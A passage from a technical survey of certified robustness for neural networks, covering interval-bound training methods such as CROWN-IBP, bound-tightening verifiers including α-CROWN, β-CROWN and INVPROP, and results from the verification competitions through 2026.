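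*Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) credits Mirman and colleagues with the first certifiably robust network trained on interval bounds. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) lists the verified errors of their method, DiffAI, as 3.4% on MNIST at a radius of 0.1 and 47.8% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Wong and colleagues had reached 3.67% and 46.11% with random projections, so neither method was clearly ahead. A second version of DiffAI, described in *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (Mirman, Singh and Vechev, 2019), could train much deeper networks, including a 34-layer residual network.

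MixTrain took another way to save computation. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *MixTrain*, kept the tighter parallel-line bounds of Neurify but computed them for only a few images in each training batch. With one image out of a batch of 50, the bounds take 2% of the usual work. The loss is

(1 − α) · (ordinary loss on the whole batch) + α · (robust loss on the sampled images)

The weight α starts at 0.8 for MNIST and 0.5 for CIFAR-10. After each pass through the data, it rises by 0.05 if the accuracy on a sample of training images exceeds a target, and falls by 0.05 otherwise.

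With this method, sampling fewer images speeds up training but lowers certified accuracy. On a small CIFAR-10 network, sampling one image per batch gave a certified accuracy of 37.6% after 15 minutes of training, while sampling 20 gave 45.4% after 2 hours and 42 minutes. The radius was 0.0348 on normalised inputs, or about 2/255 on the 0-to-1 scale.

Wang and colleagues then gave each method 12 hours on one graphics card. On a CIFAR-10 network with 62,464 hidden neurons, MixTrain reached 50.2% certified accuracy and 74.1% standard accuracy, against 49.4% and 61.9% for the random projections of Wong and colleagues. On the large MNIST network at 0.1, MixTrain reached 95.2% against 96.4%. Its advantage in certified accuracy also depended on the time limit. Wong and colleagues had used a longer schedule to certify 53.4% of the test images on a CIFAR-10 network of the same size, though with lower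 standard accuracy than MixTrain.

In this comparison, DiffAI certified no images in some tests and did not converge on the two large networks, even in its best configuration, which trained on boxes and certified with a mixture of boxes and zonotopes. Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to a difference in scale. Their radius of 0.3 meant 76 brightness levels, while a radius of 0.3 in the MNIST experiments of Mirman and colleagues meant 25. Interval training therefore still looked unreliable at large radii.

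### The recipe of Gowal and colleagues

Gowal and colleagues made interval training work at these radii by changing the loss, the treatment of the last layer and the schedule. Their method propagates intervals up to the logits, then builds worst-case logits by taking the lower end of the interval for the true class and the upper end for every other class. There may be no single input that produces all these logits, but no input in the ball can give the true class a smaller margin over any other class. The cross-entropy loss on the worst-case logits is therefore an upper bound on the loss under attack.

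The training loss mixes this bound with the ordinary loss:

loss = κ · (loss on the ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) · (loss on the worst-case logits)

With κ = 1 this is standard training, and with κ = 0 only the bound counts.

The worst-case logits bound each score separately, so Gowal and colleagues merge the last layer with the margin, as the first section described. To see how much this gains, suppose a hidden neuron's output has half-width r, and its weights in the scores of the true class and a rival are a and b. Bounding the two scores separately lowers the bound on the margin by

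(|a| + |b|)r

on account of this neuron. In the margin itself, the neuron has the single weight a − b, so the loss is only

|a − b|r

By the triangle inequality, the amount with merging is never larger than the amount without it. The two are equal if a and b have opposite signs. If a and b have the same sign, merging reduces the amount by 2r times the smaller of |a| and |b|. In the earlier example with weights 3 and 2, the reduction is 2, which raises the lower bound from −2 to 0.

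The loss can use the merged bounds in place of the margins, as in Wong and Kolter's training. Gowal and colleagues found that merging improved results slightly but consistently, especially in small networks.

During training, the weight κ on the ordinary loss falls from 1 to 1/2. The radius ε starts at 0, where the worst-case logits equal the ordinary ones, and rises slowly to a final training radius. According to Zhang and colleagues, who repeated the experiments, training on MNIST takes 60,000 steps, with ε held at 0 for the first 2,000 and rising over the next 10,000. Training on CIFAR-10 takes 3,200 epochs, or passes through the data.

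The final training radius can exceed the test radius. The best MNIST network at a test radius of 0.1 was trained at 0.2, and the best at 0.3 was trained at 0.4. On CIFAR-10, the training radius was 10% larger than the test radius. By removing one component at a time, Gowal and colleagues found that ε had to be increased gradually, and that cross-entropy gave better verified accuracy than losses that penalise each margin separately.

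### Results of 2018

Interval training lowered the best verified error for a single network on MNIST from 3.67% to 2.23% at a radius of 0.1 and from 19.32% to 8.05% at 0.3. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the error from 78.22% to 67.96% at 8/255, but at 2/255 it reached only 49.98%, higher than the 46.11% of Wong and colleagues. Gowal and colleagues observed on MNIST that the dual bound was competitive at small radii but deteriorated quickly as the radius grew.

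These figures come from an exact solver limited to ten minutes per image. When it ran out of time, Gowal and colleagues solved a linear relaxation instead and counted an image as vulnerable if that also failed. The true errors may therefore be somewhat lower.

Zhang and colleagues learned from Gowal and colleagues that training for the CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 had included an additional loss on PGD attacks. Without this loss, the verified error was 72.91%, still lower than the earlier record. The networks also differed in size. The largest had about 230,000 hidden neurons, and Gowal and colleagues could not train it with the random projections.

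Speed was part of the advantage, since it allowed larger networks and a wider search for good settings. On the small MNIST network, one epoch took the following times on the same graphics card:

| Training method | Time per epoch |
|---|---|
| Standard | 1.5 seconds |
| Interval bounds | 3.5 seconds |
| PGD attacks, seven steps | 8.5 seconds |
| Dual bound, 50 random projections | 2 minutes |

Gowal and colleagues also trained a residual network with 1.8 million hidden neurons on ImageNet, using all 1,000 classes and images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. At a radius of 1/255, its verified error was 93.87%, while a network that always gives the same answer would have 99.9%. No earlier work had certified any robustness to such perturbations on ImageNet. But the network misclassified 84.04% of the unperturbed images, against 48.84% with standard training. Even under a PGD attack, its error was 90.88%,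 against 70.03% for a network trained on such attacks.

### How training fits the network to the bound

Gowal and colleagues compared interval bounds with exact verification on the same trained networks. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

| Data and radius | Verified error, interval bounds | Verified error, exact solver | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% | 0.69 |
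| MNIST, 0.2 | 4.53% | 4.48% | 0.05 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% | 0.16 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 15.01% | 14.88% | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% | 5.90 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% | 0.48 |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 39.35% | 37.60% | 1.75 |

Interval bounds are usually far too wide to prove anything about networks with ordinary training. After training with interval bounds, they certified almost every image that the exact solver could certify at the larger radii, so the training must have produced weights that keep the bounds fairly tight. In a small experiment, Gowal and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on 13 points in the plane and compared its interval bounds with its outputs for many inputs in one ball. The box around the outputs was very loose at first and tightened as training went on.

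The fit was much looser on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the exact solver certified almost six percentage points more, possibly because narrower input intervals constrain the weights less. The solver's time limit could also hide part of the remaining difference in any row, because images it could not decide counted as errors.

The fit is specific to the interval rule. Zhang and colleagues trained four-layer convolutional networks on interval bounds and then verified them with three methods:

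| Data and radius | Interval rule | CROWN | Wong and Kolter's dual bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 5.83% | 7.05% | 8.90% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 10.68% | 65.26% | 97.77% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 58.75% | 60.83% | 62.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.34% | 82.68% | 91.44% |

The methods that usually give tighter bounds gave higher verified errors on every network. They can be looser than interval bounds because, as with DeepPoly, the linear lower bound on an unstable ReLU's output may fall below zero, whereas the interval lower bound is never negative. Comparing bounds on ordinarily trained networks therefore does not show which will be tightest on a network trained for one of them.

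A network with a tight bound can still be inaccurate. The CIFAR-10 network with a verified error of 67.96% misclassified about half of the unperturbed images. At a radius of 8/255, interval training gave a proof but less robustness against actual attacks than the best attack-based training. Under a short PGD attack, the largest interval-trained network had an error of 60.1%, compared with 52.96% for the best attack-trained network known at the time.

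### Why early training is unstable

Training starts from random weights, for which the interval rule is very loose. Shi and colleagues calculated how quickly the ranges widen in such a network. Let all weights be independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and standard deviation s, and let all biases be zero. The interval rule gives a pre-activation the width

|w₁|d₁ + |w₂|d₂ + … + |wₙ|dₙ

where dᵢ is the width of the i-th incoming interval. The average absolute value of a Gaussian weight is s√(2/π). If D is the average incoming width, the expected width of the pre-activation is therefore ns√(2/π)·D.

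The ReLU then halves the width on average. Changing the signs of all weights turns a range [l, u] into [−u, −l], and both are equally likely. After the ReLU, the widths of these two ranges always add up to u − l. For [−1, 3], for instance, they are 3 and 1. Their average is half the original width, so from one hidden layer to the next the expected width grows by the factor

½ · ns√(2/π) = ns/√(2π)

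The common Xavier initialisation sets s = 1/√n for a layer with n inputs and n outputs. For n = 100, s is 0.1 and each layer multiplies the interval width by 10/2.51, or about 4, so six layers multiply it by about 4,000. Kaiming initialisation, designed for ReLU networks, uses s = √(2/n), which gives a factor of 5.6 per layer for the same n. Shi and colleagues measured factors between 45 and 111 for the one very wide fully connected layer in a convolutional network, depending on which standard initialisation they used.

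These initialisations use standard deviations of the order of 1/√n, which keep the size of ordinary values stable but let interval widths grow rapidly. In a weighted sum of n terms with random signs, positive and negative terms partly cancel, so the result grows only in proportion to √n. Interval widths add up without cancellation, so they grow in proportion to n.

With such wide intervals, the lower bounds on the margins are strongly negative for nearly every example, and the loss contains little information about the classes. Training can reduce the loss by pushing neurons' ranges below zero, because an inactive neuron always outputs zero and its output interval has no width. But a network with too many inactive neurons has little capacity, and no gradient passes through these neurons to reactivate them. Zhang and colleagues report that training on interval bounds alone frequently diverges.

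Gradually increasing ε avoids the worst of this by starting from intervals of zero width. While ε is small, the network can learn the task and adjust its weights before the bounds dominate the loss. Shi and colleagues describe this warmup as a slow way to find a better starting point for the final training.

### CROWN-IBP

Zhang and colleagues stabilised the early phase by using tighter bounds at the beginning. Their method, CROWN-IBP, uses the shortcut from the section on linear bounds: the interval rule supplies all hidden ranges, and CROWN's backward pass runs only for the margins. The forward interval pass also gives its own lower bound on every margin, and training uses a weighted average of the two bounds:

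bound = β · (backward linear bound) + (1 − β) · (interval bound)

An average of two valid lower bounds is itself a valid lower bound, so the loss is still at least as large as the loss under the worst attack. The weight β starts at 1 and falls to 0 while ε rises. Once β reaches 0, training uses interval bounds alone and no longer needs the backward bounding pass. Zhang and colleagues return to intervals because training on linear relaxations alone did worse at large radii in their experiments.

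CROWN-IBP's backward pass bounds only one margin per incorrect class, so for ten classes it takes roughly ten times as long as an ordinary forward pass. On a small MNIST network, Wong and colleagues' random projections took eight times as long as CROWN-IBP and used four times as much memory.

Measurements during training support this explanation. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the backward bounds were much tighter than the interval bounds when ε began to rise, but the difference shrank almost to zero as the weights adapted to the interval rule. The backward bounds therefore helped when the interval bounds were least informative, and became unnecessary later.

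The next table compares the two methods on the largest architecture of Gowal and colleagues. Each entry is the lowest verified error across the three schedules for κ that Zhang and colleagues tried.

| Data and radius | Interval training | CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.75% | 2.24% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 4.75% | 4.13% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.47% | 7.02% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 14.80% | 12.06% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.19% | 46.03% |
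| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 70.81% | 66.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 78.12% | 76.80% |

The verified errors of 7.02% on MNIST at radius 0.3 and 66.94% on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 were the lowest of their time. Both come from interval bounds alone, without an exact solver. The CIFAR-10 network was also trained without a PGD loss, so the fair comparison is with the 73.52% that Gowal and colleagues verified with interval bounds when they too trained without a PGD loss.

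At 2/255, the two methods differ beyond the early phase, because β stayed at 1 throughout training and Zhang and colleagues also verified the network with the backward bound. Their verified error of 46.03% was nearly the same as the 46.11% of Wong and colleagues, and their standard error was lower, at 28.48% against 31.72%. At this radius, interval bounds were tight enough for the hidden layers but not for the margins.

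The final value of κ controls how far the network's ordinary accuracy drops. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CROWN-IBP reached its lowest verified error when trained without the ordinary loss term, with a standard error of 54.02%. When κ fell from 1 to 1/2 during training, the standard error was lower, at 45.47%, but the verified error was higher, at 69.55%.

Zhang and colleagues tested stability by training many smaller architectures with different schedules and comparing the best, median and worst results. With short schedules and no ordinary loss, interval training did not converge reliably on some networks. CROWN-IBP performed better across the schedule lengths, so its advantage did not depend on careful tuning of one network. However, its best CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255 took 3,200 epochs, with ε increasing during 1,600 of them.

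### A new initialisation and shorter schedules

Shi and colleagues set out to shorten this warmup by starting with weights that keep the intervals from widening. They require the growth factor ns/√(2π) to equal 1, which gives

s = √(2π)/n

For n = 100, the standard deviation is about 0.025, a quarter of the Xavier value. In the paper's measurements, the expected interval width stayed constant from layer to layer with this initialization, even in the layer with 32,768 inputs.

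The smaller weights shrink the ordinary values too. In a random ReLU network, the typical size of these values changes by a factor of s√(n/2) per layer. Dividing the growth factor of the interval widths by this factor gives √(n/π), which does not depend on s. At n = 100, the intervals therefore become 5.6 times as wide relative to the values with each layer. This agrees well with Wong and Kolter's random network of 100-neuron layers, where the interval rule overestimated the range about fivefold per layer. The new initialisation prevents huge losses at the start of training, but it does not tighten the bounds relative to the scores.

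Shi and colleagues combined it with two other changes, one of which was to add batch normalisation after every layer, including the fully connected hidden layer that earlier work had left unnormalised. Wong and colleagues had found that normalisation made their bounds worse by moving pre-activations towards zero. In interval training, this shift is useful because it counteracts the drift towards inactive neurons.

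The other change adds two penalties during warmup. The first applies when a layer's average interval width exceeds the input's by more than a chosen factor. The second applies when active and inactive neurons contribute very unequally to a layer's mean or variance. Both penalties fade out as ε approaches its final value, after which training continues on interval bounds alone.

Shi and colleagues tested the parts separately on a seven-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. They trained for 160 epochs, the first at ε = 0, the next 80 with ε rising and the last 79 at the full radius. The table gives averages over five runs.

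| Normalisation | New initialisation | Penalties | Standard error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | 57.08% | 69.43% |
| Convolutional layers only | No | No | 57.21% | 69.21% |
| All layers | No | No | 53.80% | 67.01% |
| All layers | Yes | No | 54.59% | 67.63% |
| All layers | No | Yes | 52.45% | 66.34% |
| All layers | Yes | Yes | 51.72% | 65.58% |

The largest improvement came from normalising the fully connected layer. With this change alone, plain interval training almost matched the 66.94% verified error that CROWN-IBP had reached with 20 times as many epochs, though on a different architecture. The new initialisation did not help on its own. Shi and colleagues suggest that it reduces the variance of the outputs, which may harm training in the early epochs, when ε is small and training is close to standard training. Normalisation also rescales the values and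 can weaken the effect of the smaller weights. Combined with the penalties, however, the initialisation lowered the verified error by a further 0.8 percentage points.

Normalisation also matters for the penalties, because without it training could satisfy the width penalty just by making all outputs small. With all three changes, the best run reached a verified error of 65.03%. It took about two and a half hours on one graphics card, whereas an accelerated version of CROWN-IBP had needed more than 14 hours on four cards to reach 66.62%. With the same 160 epochs, this version of CROWN-IBP reached 69.67% on the normalised network, worse than plain interval training.

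The shorter schedules also worked on other data. On MNIST at 0.4, the best run had a verified error of 10.82% after 70 epochs, compared with CROWN-IBP's 12.06% after 200. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the verified error at 1/255 was 82.36% after 80 epochs, while the best earlier result was 84.14% after 800.

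## Tightening neuron ranges for verification, 2020–2026

Interval training adjusts a network's weights until loose bounds are enough to certify it, which usually lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs. A verifier cannot change the weights of a finished network. From 2020, the leading verifiers therefore used more computation, mostly on graphics cards, to tighten the neuron ranges, and combined the tighter ranges with branch and bound.

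### Slopes as variables

CROWN chooses the lower bounding line of each unstable neuron by a fixed rule. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) made the slope of this line a variable, in a method now known as α-CROWN. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so gradient ascent can search for slopes that raise the lower bound on the margin. If a step takes a slope outside this range, the method moves it back to the nearer end.

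In the one-input network of the earlier sections, x lies between −1 and 1, the hidden pre-activations are z₁ = 2x + 1 and z₂ = 3x + 1, and the margin is h₂ − h₁ + 1.5. With slope a for the lower line of h₂, backward substitution gives

lower bound = a − |3a − 1.5|

CROWN sets a = 1, which gives a bound of −0.5. Gradient ascent with a step size of 0.05 lowers a by 0.1 per step. After five steps, a is 1/2 and the bound is 0.5, which is the optimum of the linear program. For any network with fixed ranges, the best bound over the slopes equals the linear program's optimum, because the slopes act as dual variables of that program.

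### How the slopes can beat a linear program

A linear program needs l and u as constants, because otherwise the slope u/(u − l) of the upper line would be a variable multiplying another variable. α-CROWN computes the hidden ranges by backward substitution, as it does the final bound, so they depend on the slopes in earlier layers. The gradient of the final bound passes through these ranges, and better slopes early in the network can shrink the triangles in later layers.

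Suppose a third neuron has pre-activation p = h₁ − h₂ and output q, and the final margin is 1.2 − q. CROWN's slope of 1 gives p the range [−1, 2]. In a linear program built on this range, the first layer's triangles limit p to at most 1, but the upper line for q runs to (2, 2) and so allows q = 4/3 at p = 1. With slope 1/2, the range of p is [−1, 1] and q cannot exceed 1.

| Method | Range of p | Lower bound on 1.2 − q |
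|---|---|---|
| Interval rule | [−4, 3] | −1.8 |
| CROWN | [−1, 2] | −0.8 |
| Linear program with CROWN's ranges | [−1, 2] | −0.13 |
| α-CROWN | [−1, 1] | 0.2 |
| True values | [−1, 0.33] | 0.87 |

Solving linear programs for the range of p too would give the same bound, 0.2. α-CROWN therefore stays within the convex relaxation barrier, but it can come close to it without a solver. Xu and colleagues found the same ordering of bounds on a trained network. The first linear program gave a much tighter bound than the unoptimised one, gradient ascent quickly produced a tighter bound still, and a new linear program with the optimised ranges improved on that only slightly.

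Each step recomputes the bounds and their gradients, and the run that Xu and colleagues plot took 200 steps. They still found that running this on a graphics card was roughly 10 to 100 times faster than solving a linear program.

The next experiment used α-CROWN inside branch and bound and compared it with BaBSR, an earlier verifier that solves a linear program for every subproblem. Both methods use the same kind of rule to choose which neuron to split. The experiment used three CIFAR-10 networks, and each property stated that no permitted perturbation of an image makes the network predict one particular wrong class. The time limit was one hour.

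| Network | BaBSR: mean time, timeouts | BaBSR: mean branches | α-CROWN: mean time, timeouts | α-CROWN: mean branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, hard properties | 2,875 s, 35.2% | 1,843 | 634 s, 13.0% | 96,755 |
| Wide | 3,326 s, 50.3% | 455 | 375 s, 8.5% | 53,481 |
| Deep | 2,855 s, 54.0% | 365 | 82 s, 1.6% | 1,439 |

The new verifier examined far more branches and still finished sooner. On the hard properties of the Base network, it took about 7 milliseconds per branch, compared with 1.6 seconds for BaBSR. Much of the speedup came from running hundreds of cases at once on the graphics card. A different dual method by Bunel and colleagues, also run on a graphics card, needed 628 seconds on the same properties, though it was slower on the Deep network, at 230 seconds.

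### Splits as multipliers: β-CROWN

When α-CROWN splits on the sign of a neuron, it replaces that ReLU with the matching linear function and otherwise ignores the condition. In the one-input network, the first neuron is inactive only if x < −1/2 and the second is active only if x ≥ −1/3, so no input makes the first inactive and the second active. With the ReLUs fixed to that case, the margin is 3x + 2.5, and its minimum over the whole input range is −0.5. The case looks unsafe although it is empty, and no neuron remains to split. Xu and colleagues proved that such a search is incomplete. Their verifier called a linear program solver to detect empty cases once 12,000 unresolved cases had accumulated.

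In *Beta-CROWN* (2021), Shiqi Wang and colleagues removed this need by including each split condition in the bound with a multiplier β ≥ 0. If a case requires z₂ < 0, then βz₂ is never positive in that case, so adding it to the margin never raises the margin. A lower bound on the sum is therefore also a lower bound on the margin. For a condition z₂ ≥ 0, the method subtracts βz₂ instead.

Take the original margin h₂ − h₁ + 1.5 and split on the sign of z₂:

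- In the case z₂ < 0, h₂ is 0 and the upper line for h₁ leaves the bound −1.5x. Its minimum is −1.5, at x = 1, an input that the case excludes. Adding ½(3x + 1) cancels the terms in x and gives 0.5.
- In the case z₂ ≥ 0, the bound is 1.5x + 1, with a minimum of −0.5 at the excluded input x = −1. Subtracting ½(3x + 1) gives 0.5 again.

Both cases succeed only when multipliers are used. Multipliers also eliminate the empty case from above, because suitable values raise its bound without limit.

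The same step narrows the ranges of other neurons. When z₂ < 0, z₁ = 2x + 1 = ⅔(3x + 1) + 1/3 is at most 1/3, so its range shrinks from [−1, 3] to [−1, 1/3]. The smaller triangle raises the bound on the margin from 0.5 to 1.17, the true minimum. In the other case, z₁ is at least 1/3, so the neuron is stable and the bound is again 1.17.

Gradient ascent tunes the multipliers together with the slopes. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), this lets a graphics card bound thousands of cases in parallel as batched matrix products, without solving a linear program for any of them.

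The main test of β-CROWN used three sets of properties from the 2020 verification competition, each property with its own image, perturbation radius and target class. β-CROWN solved more than 90% of them within ten seconds and was two to three orders of magnitude faster than CPU-based verifiers. The α-CROWN verifier of Xu and colleagues took 695, 496 and 106 seconds on average on the three sets and left 17%, 9% and 1% of the properties unsolved. β-CROWN also outperformed all earlier verifiers when it used the older BaBSR rule for choosing which neurons to split, so its lead did not depend on a better rule.

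### An exact problem for every neuron

Slopes and multipliers still leave a triangle relaxation at each unsplit neuron. A mixed-integer solver can avoid these relaxations by keeping the binary variable that records whether a neuron is active. It then minimises and maximises each pre-activation in turn to find its range. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) records that α,β-CROWN, the verifier that combines the two methods above, did this for as many neurons as the time limit allowed and used α-CROWN for the rest. In *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), the α,β-CROWN team describes taking the hidden ranges from α-CROWN instead and using the mixed-integer encoding only on smaller networks. The team had also added cutting planes, linear inequalities that all real behaviours of the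 network satisfy but some points of the relaxation violate.

An exact problem that spans the whole network becomes too large as depth grows. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues, 2024) therefore solves smaller exact problems over a moving window of layers. With a window of two, the ranges of the third layer come from a program that encodes the second and third layers exactly and starts from the ranges of the first. The window then moves forward one layer, and the next program uses the ranges just found. A longer window keeps more dependencies but makes each program harder to solve. The solver can stop as soon as it proves that a neuron is stable, since a narrower range would not change how the ReLU behaves.

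Zhao and colleagues tested this on fully connected MNIST networks with 256 neurons per hidden layer and three, five or seven layers. The table gives averages over 85 verification problems, with about 756 neurons counted per problem.

| Method | Mean range width | Stable neurons | Unstable neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval rule | 2,028 | 122 | 634 |
| CROWN | 96 | 454 | 302 |
| α-CROWN | 54 | 487 | 269 |
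| Exact problems over all earlier layers | 12.9 | 654 | 102 |
| Exact problems over a moving window | 12.4 | 654 | 102 |

CROWN's ranges were 21 times narrower than those from the interval rule. Optimising the slopes, as α-CROWN does, nearly halved their width, and solving exact problems over a moving window narrowed them by another factor of four. In the worst case, a complete search would have to check 2^269 cases with α-CROWN's ranges and 2^102 with those from the moving window.

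The window gave slightly narrower ranges than the full network, although its programs contain less information. The likely reason is the time limit of 30 seconds per program, because a solver makes less progress on a larger program in that time. The best bound the solver has proven when time runs out is still valid.

Computing these ranges takes far more hardware than computing α-CROWN's. For each problem, Zhao and colleagues ran 512 processor threads for up to a minute per layer, or up to 8.5 hours of thread time per layer. That is practical for a few hundred neurons but not for the hundreds of thousands in a large image classifier.

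### Assuming that a counterexample exists

A verifier looking for a counterexample can ignore all inputs with a positive margin, so the ranges of hidden neurons need to cover only the remaining inputs. Ehlers's linear programs already included this restriction in 2017. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) brought it into bound propagation with INVPROP, which runs on a graphics card and needs no solver.

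INVPROP gives the output condition a multiplier γ ≥ 0, much as β-CROWN does for a split. Suppose the margin of the one-input network is h₂ − h₁ + 0.9. Its true minimum is about 0.57, but the linear program gives −0.1 and cannot settle the question. Now assume that the margin is at most 0. Subtracting γ times the margin from z₁ cannot lower it for any such input, so an upper bound on the difference also bounds z₁. With the lower line h₂ ≥ 3x + 1 and the upper line h₁ ≤ 1.5x + 1.5,

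z₁ ≤ (2x + 1) − γ(1.5x + 0.4)

and γ = 4/3 gives z₁ ≤ 0.47. A similar calculation with h₂ ≥ 0 gives z₁ ≥ 0.2. The range has shrunk from [−1, 3] to [0.2, 0.47], and the neuron is now stable. Since h₂ ≥ 0 and h₁ = z₁ ≤ 0.47, the margin is at least 0.43. This contradicts the assumption, so no counterexample exists.

In ordinary bound propagation, a neuron's range depends only on earlier layers, so one sweep from input to output is enough. INVPROP also uses the output condition, which makes every range depend on later layers too. It therefore sweeps over the network repeatedly until the bounds stop improving.

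Kotha and colleagues report that the repeated sweeps narrowed the ranges in the second hidden layer by two orders of magnitude on a control problem, where the task was to enclose all states from which a neural controller would steer a system into an obstacle. The input there is restricted only to the valid state space, so the ranges start out almost uninformative. In robustness verification, the small ball around an image already limits the ranges, so a gain of that size is much less likely. Even so, INVPROP proved more robustness properties than earlier tools on several benchmarks, including one with a network of 167,000 neurons, and it is now part of α,β-CROWN.

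Conditions of both kinds can also shrink the input box. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) does this inside branch and bound. Each split, or the assumption of a counterexample, gives a linear inequality in the input, and the verifier cuts off the part of the box that violates it. In the one-input network, the case z₂ < 0 shortens the input interval from [−1, 1] to [−1, −1/3]. The interval rule alone then gives z₁ the range [−1, 1/3], the same range that β-CROWN obtained with a multiplier. Clipping the box makes it practical to update hidden ranges in many cases at once, where a full round of backward passes for each case would take too long.

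### Affine and doubleton arithmetic

In *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again*, Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024) used tools from the rigorous simulation of dynamical systems, where loose intervals were a known problem. Enclosing a set in a new box after every step adds volume, which they call the wrapping effect. They calculated its size for layers that apply random rotations or reflections in n dimensions. These layers preserve all lengths, so the smallest box around the true set widens only once, by a factor of about √(2n/π), however many layers follow. Interval bound propagation widens its box by this factor at every layer. For n = 100 the factor is about 8, so after five layers the interval box is about 4,000 times wider than the smallest box.

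Affine arithmetic avoids the effect because its representation, which is the same as that of DeepZ's zonotopes, is exact on weighted sums. Every unstable ReLU adds an unknown, so the representation grows as the set moves through the network.

Doubleton arithmetic keeps the errors in a separate term. It describes the possible values of a layer as

x + Cr + Qq

where x is the centre, Cr carries the linear dependence on the input, and Qq collects the accumulated errors. The vectors r and q range over boxes. After each activation, the method folds the new errors into Qq and chooses a new matrix Q, often by turning the coordinate axes to fit the error set. The number of error terms therefore stays tied to the size of the layer. But this requires products of full matrices, which makes the method expensive.

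For networks trained without interval bounds, both kinds of arithmetic gave ranges much closer to the true ones than the interval rule did. The two gave similarly wide ranges, but affine arithmetic was orders of magnitude faster on large networks, so Krukowski and colleagues recommend it. For networks trained on interval bounds, they consider the interval rule reasonable.

### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

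By 2025 the strongest approach had settled into the combination of methods used by α,β-CROWN. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists these as jointly optimised hidden and final bounds, branch and bound with split multipliers, cutting planes, and a mixed-integer solver for smaller networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 3,373 problems in 24 main-track benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 of 2,400 possible points. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 2,279, and the zonotope-based PyRAT came third with 1,814.

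| Tool | Main techniques | Properties proven | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Optimised linear bounds, splitting, cutting planes | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | Linear bounds with optimised slopes, zonotopes, splitting | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes, splitting | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| SuperSimple | CROWN, then α-CROWN, no splitting | 544 | 1,007 |
| Agate | Interval rule, input splitting | 254 | None valid |

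SuperSimple is a deliberately plain baseline. It found most of the counterexamples with an ordinary PGD attack, but it proved just over a quarter as many properties as the winner. The benchmarks exaggerate this difference, because several of them leave out properties that CROWN can prove without splitting. Agate was an unfinished tool, and a late programming error invalidated its counterexamples.

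How hard a network is to verify depends as much on its type as on its size. On two residual networks for CIFAR-100, with up to 19 convolutional layers and 3.8 million weights, α,β-CROWN settled 160 of 200 problems within 100 seconds each. The vision transformers in the competition were much smaller, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights, and their perturbation radius was only 1/255. The competition also included VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million weights, but some of its 18 properties allow changes to only a single pixel, which makes them far easier to settle than one would expect from the number of weights.

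Complete verification is still slow even for networks trained to be certified. For one benchmark, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of six convolutional networks trained with interval bounds, and it reached the limit of 1,000 seconds per property on 2,994 of them (5%). The share of timeouts was largest for a wide CIFAR-10 network at radius 2/255, which had a certified accuracy of 60.3% with another 14.3% of images undecided. The narrower network had a certified accuracy of 66.0% with 6.6% undecided. The true robust accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6% for the wide network and from 66.0% to 72.6% for the narrower one, so either network could be the more robust one.

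Other work speeds up the computation of existing bounds. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, November 2026) presents a system called Scepter. Which neurons a bound can refer to depends largely on the network's architecture, not on its weights or the input region. Scepter therefore determines these neurons once per architecture and generates a program for the remaining arithmetic. For DeepPoly, this program ran 5.7 times as fast as auto_LiRPA, the library on which α,β-CROWN is built.

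Scepter completed the DeepPoly analysis on ResNet50, which has 2.9 million neurons, and VGG-16, which has 13.6 million. The largest network any competing implementation completed had about 968,000. In exact arithmetic, Scepter's bounds are identical to those of the general program, so completing the analysis of a network this large does not by itself prove a useful property of it. Speed helps most when the verifier splits the input. With a limit of 25 seconds per problem, input splitting with Scepter proved 68 properties on which the same procedure timed out with auto_LiRPA.

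### Where interval ranges remain in use

Despite these improvements, verifiers still compute interval ranges in several situations. Interval ranges are exact in the first layer, and Zhao et al. and Le et al. also use them as a starting point for the later layers. CROWN-type ranges need much more memory, so interval ranges may be the only ones that fit when a network is very large.

Interval ranges are also useful when a network has few inputs and a verifier can cut the input box into pieces small enough that even coarse bounds suffice. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes processing tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics card. In the competition, the best tools proved 139 properties on the aircraft networks, which have five inputs. Agate proved 85 with the interval rule and splitting, while SuperSimple proved 54 with optimised linear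 bounds and no splitting.

### Rounding errors

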